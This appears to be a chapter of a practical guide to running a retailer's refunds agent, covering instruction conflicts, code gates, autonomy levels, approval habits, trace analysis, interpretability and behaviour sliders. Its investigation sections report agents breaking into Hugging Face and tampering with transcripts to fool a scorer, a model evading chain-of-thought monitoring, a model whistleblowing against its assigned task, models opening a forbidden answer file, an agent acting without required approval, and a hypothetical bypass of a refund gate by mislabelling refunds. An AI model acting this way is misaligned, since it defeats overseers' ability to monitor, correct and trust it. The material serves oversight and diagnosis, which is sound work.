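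The rate of disclosure varies a lot with the model and the task. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flag or hedge a conflict and found them in at most 2.9% of replies, though many of their tasks called for a file or a tool call, which leaves little room for comment. *ConInstruct* (2025) found higher rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. When instructions contained one or two contradictions, 32% of its responses showed some awareness of the conflict, compared with 64% when they contained five or six. A retailer that introduces a single contradiction is in the first group, where the model disclosed conflicts less often.

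The gap between 72% and 22% suggests an easy precaution. Before release, the retailer can ask a model whether the new rule conflicts with each existing instruction in turn. The models overlooked more than a quarter of even fairly obvious conflicts, so a person should also read the full prompt and the policy articles that the agent looks up.

### Choosing the control

Three rules cover most changes. A limit that must hold every time goes into code, and anything that takes judgement goes into instructions. A habit that should last for years and affect nearly every conversation may be worth training into the model.

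The cut-off for late returns is a limit, and code can apply it. The order database holds the delivery date and the date of each customer's first purchase, so a permission gate on the discretionary payment can block it from day 45 onwards and send the five-year customers to staff. But no database records whether the kettle really stopped heating. The model has to judge that from the conversation, with an instruction along these lines:

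> First decide whether our policy requires this refund, for example because the item is faulty or we sent the wrong one. If it does, pay it, however late the request is. If it does not, and the item arrived more than 44 days ago, explain that we can offer store credit. Send the case to staff if the customer has bought from us for at least five years, or if you cannot confirm the delivery date.

Part of this instruction deliberately repeats the gate, as with the €100 limit. The instruction also puts the exception for owed refunds before the refusal, so a model that reads "44 days" is less likely to refuse the kettle refund.

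The model still chooses between the two payment actions, so it could bypass the gate by describing the unwanted coat as faulty and paying for it as an owed refund. The retailer should watch for owed refunds rising above the usual 5,200 and check a sample of the new fault claims.

Hard limits in code can also be too blunt, and they work best when they treat each case alike. A cap of 1,200 discretionary refunds a month would hit the target exactly, but at the old rate of 60 a day the allowance would run out on day 20. A customer who wrote on the 25th would then be refused a refund that someone with the same request got on the 3rd.

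#### How many instructions can a model follow?

The case for putting limits in code grows stronger as the system prompt gets longer. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules at once, such as words to include or avoid and an exact closing sentence. A program checked every rule. The table gives the percentage of essays that obeyed all of them.

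| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |

The paper has not been peer reviewed, and rules about words in an essay are not much like a refund policy. The scoring is also harsh, because one slip fails the whole essay. If a model followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, and its slips were independent, fewer than 2% of its essays would pass. A model could therefore score near zero while following most of its rules most of the time.

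The failure rate of the particular rule matters more to the retailer. If the agent ignored the late-return rule in 5% of the 700 cases and no gate blocked the refunds, it would pay 35 too many. That would move the target measure by about a third of a percentage point, which is tolerable, but the same failure rate on customer identity checks would not be.

However, a model can follow a rule much less reliably when the prompt contains other rules. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 obeyed a limit on line length in code 99% and 97% of the time when it was the only style rule, but 20% and 2% of the time when five other rules were added. Current models are considerably stronger, but the result is a good reason to test a new instruction inside the full prompt rather than by itself.

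Real agent prompts are probably harder to follow than lists of words. Kutomanov's review includes AgentIF, a test built from the instructions of working agent applications. These instructions mix tool descriptions and format rules with conditions, which also make up most of a refund policy. The best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

Some studies in the review also suggest remedies. In experiments by Mittal, repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100% when models had a demanding second task. The second task reduced compliance most for requirements about the end of an answer and barely affected prohibitions. The retailer could combine this repetition with harness code that adds the late-return instruction beside the order record only when an item arrived more than 44 days ago. The model would then have one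 fewer rule to follow in most conversations, and would see this rule near the order details when it applied.

Formatting seems to matter less than people expect. Eliav found no layout that was reliably best. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two of the five models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the other.

#### When training is worth it

The evidence for the rule about training is weaker. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to put a developer's instructions above a user's. Laddha and colleagues found that when these models acted at all, they usually followed the operator's policy over a later line that contradicted it. The Qwen models, whatever their size, followed the policy in less than half of such conflicts. The two families differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that this training caused the difference, but it fits the idea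 that a general habit, such as favouring company policy over a customer's demands, should be trained into the weights.

Training can also improve a general habit only modestly. AdvancedIF, another study in Kutomanov's review, trained Llama 4 Maverick with a reward for meeting every requirement of a task, and the model's score rose by 6.7 points. A target of 12%, like a holiday returns policy, may in any case change too soon to be worth training into a model.

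### Recording the reason

Six months later, someone will find the 44-day rule and wonder whether it is safe to remove. A platform's log can show what changed, but the details Morgan lists for Ada's log do not include the reason for the change, so the retailer has to write that down itself.

A useful record of this change would contain the managers' decision, the old and new wording, the six example cases, the target and guard measures with their starting values, and the name of the person who can reverse it. It would also state the assumption behind the rule, that most customers with very late returns will accept store credit and come back. If that assumption turns out to be false, the rule should be withdrawn even if the agent follows it perfectly.

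The review date should fall before conditions change. A rule that starts in September needs a review before the holidays, when gifts may reach their recipients weeks after delivery. Ada can limit an instruction to particular markets or audiences, and it keeps new instructions created through its API off until someone enables them. A person still has to schedule the review and carry it out.

### Autonomy as a separate setting

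The change also gives the agent less autonomy, even though its model and tools are the same. Staff now decide two hundred requests that the agent used to settle alone.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capabilities. Each of its five levels is named for the role left to the user. The paper counts whoever makes the initial request as the user, which here would be the customer. The table puts a clerk in that role instead, because a company mostly needs to know how far its own staff are involved.

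| Level | The person's role | How the refunds agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk handles the request and asks the agent to look up an order or draft a letter |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the work, and the clerk can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the clerk's views, for example on how much wear is acceptable |
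| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for a specified action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent settles everything, and the clerk can only read the logs or switch it off |

The retailer's agent works at level 4 for refunds above €100 and close to level 5 for most smaller ones. Agents commonly work at more than one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) places Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at levels 1 to 4, depending on the mode its user selects. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, uses the same five levels and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

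Because autonomy is separate from capability, the retailer can switch to a better model without raising the €100 limit. Feng and colleagues propose a test, called an assisted evaluation, that could help it decide whether to raise the limit. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen standard, a person starts approving or rejecting its actions, then giving advice, and so on until the agent meets the standard. The retailer could use its guard measure as the standard and find out how much help the agent needs to keep mistaken refusals below 3%. The result would be an upper limit on autonomy, and the managers could still choose a lower level.

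### What people do with approval

Level 4 works only if the approver pays attention. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at this level, and the best data on it come from programmers.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions through Claude Code and the company's API. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users seem to stop checking each action in advance and instead step in when something looks wrong.

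That is a reasonable way to supervise, but we can't tell from the figures whether it is safe. People who complete 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the trend may come from users changing a setting that never suited them. Outside data support the view that users supervise actively. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that people often interrupted Claude Code or corrected it afterwards, even when they left all the programming to it. The agent asked for clarification only about 3% of the time, so users had to notice most problems themselves.

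In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company replaced these prompts with automatic review by default for most subscribers. Anthropic, which sells the product, said automatic review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless, since most of the actions were probably harmless. Hyrax, a software vendor, cites Anthropic data in which users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so people apparently do exercise judgement when the question is substantial and comes up only occasionally.

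An organisation should also check that an approval setting works as labelled. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". Creating a draft is a minor action, but the study found no way to turn off this automatic approval except by blocking the tool.

The retailer could have sent all 1,800 discretionary refunds to staff for approval without changing the agent's instructions. At three minutes each, this would take 90 hours a month. If staff approved 97%, as programmers do with Claude Code's prompts, 1,746 refunds would still go out, and the refund rate would fall only from 18% to about 17.5%. Under the exception for long-standing customers, staff review 200 cases, which takes ten hours, and can approve no more than 100, so they have to compare the cases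 before they decide.

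## Finding out why an agent behaves as it does

The retailer's managers chose a cut-off for late returns without knowing why their agent pays discretionary refunds in 18% of requests. Staff had sorted the 1,800 refunds by how late the items came back, which showed what the agent had paid for. The cause could be a line in the system prompt, something in the policy articles, the way customers write, or a tendency the model learned in training. Each cause needs a different remedy, and removing it might also stop refunds the managers want to keep.

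| Method | What it can show | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and grouping traces | What the agent did, and in which kinds of case | Stored records of its work |
| Controlled comparison | Which fact or instruction made a difference | A way to rerun the agent on altered inputs |
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote on the way to a decision | The reasoning text, which laboratories often supply only as a summary |
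| Self-report | How the model accounts for its behaviour when someone asks | The ordinary interface |
| Inspection of internals | What the model computed | The model's weights |

A company that rents a closed model, meaning one whose weights the laboratory keeps private, can use only the first four.

### What happened, and how often

The obvious place to start is reading a few dozen traces. Each one shows which order the agent looked up, which policy article it retrieved, what it wrote to the customer and which payment action it used. This often reveals simple causes, such as a lookup that returns no delivery date. But nobody will read all 10,000 traces, because that would take 500 hours at three minutes each.

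Clustering lets staff cover the rest. Software turns each conversation into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar topics, and groups conversations whose numbers are close. A language model then reads a sample from each group and labels it, for example "parcel arrived late" or "gift in the wrong size". If the agent pays discretionary refunds in 45% of the conversations about gifts, against 18% overall, the gift conversations are worth examining more closely.

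A pattern in the traces is only a correlation. People returning gifts may also write more politely than other customers, and the log does not show whether the gift or the politeness affected the decision. Suppose 600 of the 1,800 refunds went to people who had been customers for at least five years, and the other 1,200 went to newer customers. The instruction to "be generous with long-standing customers" would seem to have had no effect on those 1,200 refunds, but the retailer should test this before acting on it.

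An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how hard trace reading can be. In July, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board as evidence, as Henry recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). This was too much for a small team to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

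The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy either. The agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to read them. METR found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out having missed better attempts.

A refunds agent has little opportunity for this as long as the harness writes the log and the agent cannot edit it. The weakness of AI readers matters more to the retailer, because a language model will label its clusters of conversations. Staff can check the labels by reading 100 random conversations and counting how many the software put in the wrong group.

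### Changing one thing at a time

The best way to find out what made a difference is to rerun past requests many times with and without a single change. This is a controlled comparison, and engineers call it an ablation when the change removes a component. It works through the ordinary interface if the vendor lets the retailer replace the payment tool with a dummy and hold everything else constant.

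*Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, shows how much can be learned about the causes of an agent's behaviour without access to the model's internals. The researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a model with published weights, to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review showing that its largest client was using its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs the model blew the whistle, for instance by adding its concerns to the email. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero, so the review was the trigger.

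Singh and colleagues then tested what in the review mattered. The model's written reasoning suggested several motives, including legal duty, the interests of investors, the company's reputation and ethical objections to surveillance, so they edited the files to remove the basis for one motive at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered the whistleblowing rate from 65% to 35%. Most of the other edits lowered it by around ten percentage points, and the one about the company's reputation had almost no effect. The rate approached zero, at about 3%, only when the researchers combined several edits.

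Testing factors separately can miss a real cause, because when a model has several sufficient reasons to do something, removing one leaves the others in place. They found that moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself but produced a noticeable drop once several other motives were gone.

Singh and colleagues also kept the content the same and changed who would receive the email. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when writing to the board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A model concerned only with ethics would presumably have told the regulator more often. The recipient's financial stake in the company seems to have mattered too.

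The method's main weakness is that people can misjudge what they have changed. If the retailer deletes "be generous with long-standing customers", it removes both the reference to a group of customers and the word "generous", which may be the prompt's only hint of leniency. A third version, "be generous with customers of at least five years' standing", would help to separate their effects. Results are also specific to the model tested. DeepSeek v3.2 never blew the whistle in the same situation, so the retailer would have to repeat its comparisons after switching models.

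#### Two suspects in the refunds agent

The retailer suspects the sentence about long-standing customers. It also suspects a worked example in one of the policy articles, in which a clerk accepts a coat on day 40 as a gesture of goodwill. It reruns 2,000 past requests, three times each, with four versions of the agent. Suppose these are the shares that end in a discretionary refund:

| | Example kept | Example removed |
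|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 18% | 18% |
| Sentence removed | 14% | 9% |

If the retailer had tested only the example, it would have concluded that the example had no effect. But when the sentence is removed, the example accounts for five percentage points. With 2,000 requests, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, though a difference of one point could be.

The retailer can also check which customers' refunds depended on the sentence. Removing only that sentence would stop about 400 refunds a month. If half of those refunds had gone to people who had been customers for less than five years, the conclusion from the traces would be wrong, and "be generous" would apparently have influenced the model's decisions about all customers.

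Suppose the dates show that about 250 of those 400 refunds were for items no more than 14 days late, which the managers had decided to keep paying for. The more urgent problem is that the new instruction tells the agent what to do after day 44 but doesn't tell it to pay for returns between day 31 and day 44. The agent has been paying for those partly because of the old sentence. If the retailer deletes that sentence along with the other growth-era wording, it also has to add a line that covers those two weeks. Otherwise the agent will start refusing customers like the one who returned unworn shoes on day 38.

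### The reasoning that the model writes down

Many current models write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Because each new token depends partly on the text so far, this reasoning can contribute to the decision, whereas an explanation requested afterwards cannot. But a lot of the computation happens in the activations and is not written out. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, compares the chain of thought to a maths student's scrap paper.

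Reading an agent's written reasoning is still worthwhile. Singh and colleagues began their investigations this way, which gave them most of the hypotheses they later tested. Reading the reasoning can also give early warning. Henry quotes OpenAI's estimate that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

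The reasoning can leave out what caused the agent's decision. How often it does so depends on the model, the task and the kind of influence, but an organisation can measure the rate for its own agent once a controlled comparison has identified a real influence. Suppose the retailer finds 50 requests that its agent paid in every run with the sentence about long-standing customers and refused in every run without it. The sentence clearly affected those decisions. If the reasoning mentions the customer's history, or generosity of any kind, in only 20 of the 50 cases, it omits the cause 60% of the time.

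Ranking a model's reasons by how often it gives them can also misrepresent their relative effects. Kimi K2.5 justified its whistleblowing with many motives at once, and the one it cited most often did not have the largest effect.

The newest models may make this method less useful. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The model's system card, a longer safety document, called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast reported that the score for controlling the chain of thought rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

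OpenAI cautioned that its findings came largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and took this to suggest that evasion may mostly be possible on tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from software that reads the reasoning, less revealing reasoning could explain some of the difference.

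The results from adversarial tests do not apply directly to the refunds agent, because nobody is instructing it to hide anything. But they do mean that a more capable model will not necessarily write more informative reasoning, so the retailer should measure the omission rate again whenever it changes models. OpenAI concluded that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Asking the agent

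The retailer can also ask the agent why it paid a refund. Another model with the same record of the case could give much the same answer, so a sensible explanation does not show that the agent has any special knowledge of itself.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, sets four conditions for a model's description of its internal state to count as introspective awareness. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different description. The link between state and description must be internal, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own output does not qualify. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state before describing it. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for this last condition.

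To test for grounding, Lindsey used concept injection. He recorded a model's activations while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents "all caps". He then added this list to the model's activations while asking it whether it noticed an injected thought. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 reported noticing something unusual and linked it to loudness or shouting. It did so before the injection had affected any output that the model could have read for clues.

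Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best layer and strength, and the released models almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. Even in the successful trials, only the detection and the name of the concept could be verified. When the model added that the thought felt "overly intense", it may have made that up.

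Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what a company wants to know. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's response and then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word, the model said the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on an internal state, which is evidence of introspection. However, Lindsey had produced that state, and the model claimed the intention as its own.

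#### Later tests on open models

Researchers have since repeated concept injection on models with published weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the ability to detect injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, and traced it to training on pairs of better and worse answers. Before that training, the model could not detect injections, reporting an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one.

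The trained model detected far more injections when the researchers removed a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. One explanation is that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, which suppresses correct reports as well as false ones. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) got a similar improvement from a Qwen model just by adding a document to the prompt with arguments that AI introspection is possible.

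| Study | Model and conditions | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, best settings | About 20%, concept also named correctly | Near zero |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, unaltered | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B, ordinary prompt | 0.3% | Not given here |
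| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.6 points higher than with the ordinary prompt |

The rows measure slightly different things, because Lindsey counts a success only if the model also names the concept. By that stricter standard, Gemma's success rate rose from 4.6% before the removal to 24.1% after it.

Detecting an injected concept and identifying it are separate abilities. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models often noticed an injection but guessed the wrong concept, with apples a common guess. There were no false alarms in 30 control trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama, but with so few trials the true rates could still be several per cent.

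The wording of the question matters too. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, models that were given no explanation of the experiment and asked only whether they noticed anything unusual detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms. An ordinary manager's question is closer to that version than to the careful prompts that worked best.

All these experiments test whether a model can notice something that researchers planted in it. But a company wants to know what led to an ordinary decision, and Lindsey says it is unclear how his results carry over to natural conditions. He cites earlier studies that come closer, in which models could identify tendencies they had acquired in training or predict their own behaviour. Most of those studies did not examine activations, so they could not establish how the models' statements related to their internal states.

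Suppose the refunds agent, when asked about its habits, says it gives long-standing customers some leeway and applies the policy strictly to everyone else. The reruns support the first half of that answer but contradict the second, because the same sentence also made the agent more generous to newer customers. Asking the agent is an easy way to collect hypotheses, and the retailer can test each one by rerunning cases.

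### Inside the model

For anyone with access to the model's weights, the simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to detect a property of the text. To build one, researchers collect texts with and without the property, run the model on both sets, and record the activations.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains how a probe works with an imaginary model of three neurons. If its activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] on texts about cats, those numbers define a direction for "cat". To score a new text, the probe multiplies each of the text's activations by the corresponding number and adds the results. A text with activations [0.9, 0.1, 0.4] scores 0.86, and one with [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers and a threshold fitted to the examples.

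Probes need little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway, and companies already use them in live products. Booth reports that Anthropic uses them to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, works with the interpretability company Goodfire to detect personal data in text in several languages, according to Web Directions' *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. However, a probe can find only the property it was trained to find. It also shows only that information is present in the model, not that the model used it. A probe might detect a customer's loyalty in the refunds agent's activations even if loyalty had no effect on the decision.

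Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of properties in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. The patterns are called features, and researchers work out what each one stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of which responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. (Anthropic could also turn that feature up to change the model's behaviour, which is the subject of the next section.)

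Features have since lost some of their appeal. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious, or to text with no apparent connection. For practical jobs such as lie detection, features generally did no better than simpler methods. According to Web Directions, Goodfire's own staff have said that features did worse than ordinary probes on some detection tasks.

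Other tools translate activations into words. The logit lens applies the model's final step to activations from a middle layer, which shows the words that the model would favour at that point. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used it on the Qwen model that usually denied any injection. The middle layers contained clear signs, missing from the model's self-reports, that it had detected an injection, but these signs faded in the last few layers.

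The words still need interpreting. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the lens linked one end of a direction to "facts" and "knowledge" and the other to "confused" and "ambiguous". The researchers suggested that the direction represents something like confidence. This is plausible, but a list of words cannot prove it. Newer tools use a language model trained to describe activations in full sentences. These descriptions are easier to read, but like self-reports, they can be fluent and wrong.

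A retailer that fine-tunes its own copy of an open model can also use model diffing, which means running the original and fine-tuned versions on the same texts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. After narrow training, the difference can hint at what the training examples contained, even when the texts are unrelated to those examples. If the retailer had trained the model on past decisions by lenient clerks, the comparison might reveal the leniency before the agent served any customers. But a difference shows only that training changed something, and the retailer would still have to find out whether the change affects refunds.

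These tools have mostly been shown to work on questions much simpler than an agent's work. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought. He searched METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident and found no mention of activations or interpretability. The investigators could not even question the main model involved, and OpenAI said that the model was not available to its own researchers either.

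### Goodfire and the engineering argument

Goodfire, an American startup, is the most prominent company selling this kind of inspection as a practical tool. Its chief executive's essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* compares models with ordinary software, which engineers can read, edit and debug. His main example is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before release that the model's behaviour was off. He argues that with better tools, OpenAI could have traced that impression to a specific change inside the model instead of learning about the problem from users.

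The argument has some force, because whoever runs a model has access to everything it computes and can repeat and alter any experiment, which biologists can rarely do with a living brain. But the essay concedes that current methods are limited to aggregate behaviour and do not yet explain what went wrong in an individual run, and that success is not guaranteed.

In 2026 Goodfire turned its methods into a product called Silico, which combines a workspace for training and debugging models with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Goodfire says customers can use it to break a model down into interpretable features, run diagnostics on its internal representations and debug its failures. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast episode with Goodfire's chief technology officer, puts the enterprise price at $1,000 per seat per month. Research projects with Goodfire's engineers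 can cost seven figures.

Goodfire aims Silico at companies that train or fine-tune models. A retailer that rents a closed model has no model it can connect to Silico. If it fine-tuned an open model, it could in principle use Silico, and the model's size might not be an obstacle. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire says it has used one of its methods, which predicts how training data will change a model, on open models as large as Kimi K3.

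#### What outsiders have confirmed

Goodfire's basic methods are better supported than its larger promises. Several laboratories and universities have independently built probes and features, and agree that activations contain readable information about what a model is processing. Leonard Bereska of the University of Amsterdam, who has worked in the field, thinks Silico looks useful but objects to the word "engineering". "In reality, they are adding precision to the alchemy," he says in *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs*.

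The performance figures come from Goodfire itself. In *Understand and debug your AI model*, it reports that one of its interventions cost about 90 times less than using a language model as a judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks. In November 2026 it published a training method that uses probes to discourage cheating. Researchers gave models maths puzzles and an off-limits file of answers. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire says that penalising the internal signs of cheating sharply reduced this behaviour. According to Booth, Goodfire had tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

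In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made the bolder claim that many single neurons can be interpreted. Many researchers had believed this was hopeless because each neuron responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued that it detects pointed shapes, since it also responded to cats and pool tables but not to a snail. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, is about 90%, though he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately.

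thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the claim and the reactions to it, calls the work a solid contribution that is overstated in places. The rise from 1.7% to 90% compares different models and different methods. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more basic objection in the Hindustan Times article. People may be able to make sense of part of what a neuron does and still have no guarantee that they have the whole picture, especially when it acts in combination with others. For the retailer, even a correct label on every neuron would leave open how they combined to approve a particular refund.

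Goodfire is one of four outside groups working with OpenAI's internal models, access that few outsiders have had, under an arrangement announced in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones criticises the description of Goodfire's remit as the vaguest of the four. The arrangement suggests that OpenAI expects Goodfire's methods to be useful, but only the results can show whether they are. In a convincing test, outsiders would plant a known cause of a behaviour in a large model and compare how quickly people find it with Silico and with reruns alone.

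None of this explains why the refunds agent still pays discretionary refunds in 9% of requests after the retailer has removed both the sentence and the example. The habit may come from the model's training, but the retailer cannot inspect the model to find out. It could switch to an open model and inspect that one, but it would then be studying a different agent, and two models can behave quite differently with the same files, as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 did. The retailer would do better to write down exactly which discretionary refunds it wants, rerun the 2,000 requests, and see whether the agent follows the instruction or the old habit.

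## How behaviour sliders are built and how well they hold

After two deletions cut discretionary refunds from 18% of requests to 9%, a manager may well want a slider that can set the rate to 12%. Tone sliders already exist, such as ChatGPT's style settings. Researchers have also built sliders for formality, risk-taking and the kind of person a model assumes it is talking to.

Suppose the retailer had a leniency slider marked from 0 to 10. To be usable, it would need four properties:

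- More of the setting gives more of the behaviour. Each move upwards raises the share of discretionary refunds, over the whole range.
- The steps are roughly even. If setting 5 gave 11% and setting 6 gave 17%, the retailer could not get 12%.
- Other behaviour stays put. Mistaken refusals remain below 3%, and the tone of the agent's letters does not change.
- The scale survives a change of task or model. A 5 means much the same on gift returns in January, or on next year's model, as it did on ordinary returns in September.

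### A level written into the prompt

The easiest slider to build is a number in the prompt. Software writes a line such as "formality: 2/7", and moving the handle changes the number. This works with any model, including one rented from a provider. But 2/7 does not correspond to a fixed amount of formality.

In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well such numbers work. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write texts at levels from 1 to 7, and had a second model rate how strongly each text showed the quality in question. On an ideal slider, each step up would raise the rating by one point. With numbers in the prompt, each step raised it by 0.32 points on average, so going from level 1 to level 7 raised the rating by only about two points instead of six.

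Written instructions can be just as hard to calibrate. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered 40 simulated agents running on Llama-3.3-70B a choice between a certain 50 points and a 50% chance of winning a prize. Without instructions, the agents began to gamble when the prize reached about 125 points, which is slightly cautious because the two options are worth the same on average at 100. Telling them to be "barely risky" changed nothing. When told to be "slightly risky", they gambled for prizes of 20 to 25 points, even though the gamble was then worth, on average, about a quarter of the safe option or less.

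A slider can also change the mix of worked examples in a prompt. Fan and colleagues gave the agents six examples with written reasoning and varied how many of them took the gamble. The mix had little effect, and the agents always switched at prizes of 97 to 101 points. In another game, where a player accepts or rejects a share of 100 points, changing the mix gradually moved the lowest acceptable offer between about 10 and 40 points. The retailer could try this with example refund decisions, but it would have to test whether the mix affects its own agent's decisions.

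### Changing the word probabilities

Zhang and colleagues built an alternative that acts on the probabilities from which the software picks each token. At every step, it calculates them twice, once with a phrase such as "in a formal tone" in the prompt and once without. The difference is the effect of the phrase, and the slider multiplies that effect by a number, λ:

log p(token at setting λ) = log p(token without the phrase) + λ × [log p(token with the phrase) − log p(token without the phrase)]

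At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, at 1 it has its ordinary effect, and above 1 the software exaggerates it. Suppose a letter can open with either "Hi" or "Dear". Without the phrase, the probabilities are 80% and 20%. With it, both are 50%, so the phrase has made "Dear" four times as likely relative to "Hi". Each further unit of λ multiplies the ratio of "Dear" to "Hi" by four again.

| λ | "Hi" | "Dear" |
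|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 6% | 94% |

The first two steps each raise the probability of "Dear" by 30 percentage points, but the last adds only 14 because the probability is approaching 100%. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar flattening in whole texts at a λ of about 3.3, so they end their slider at 3.

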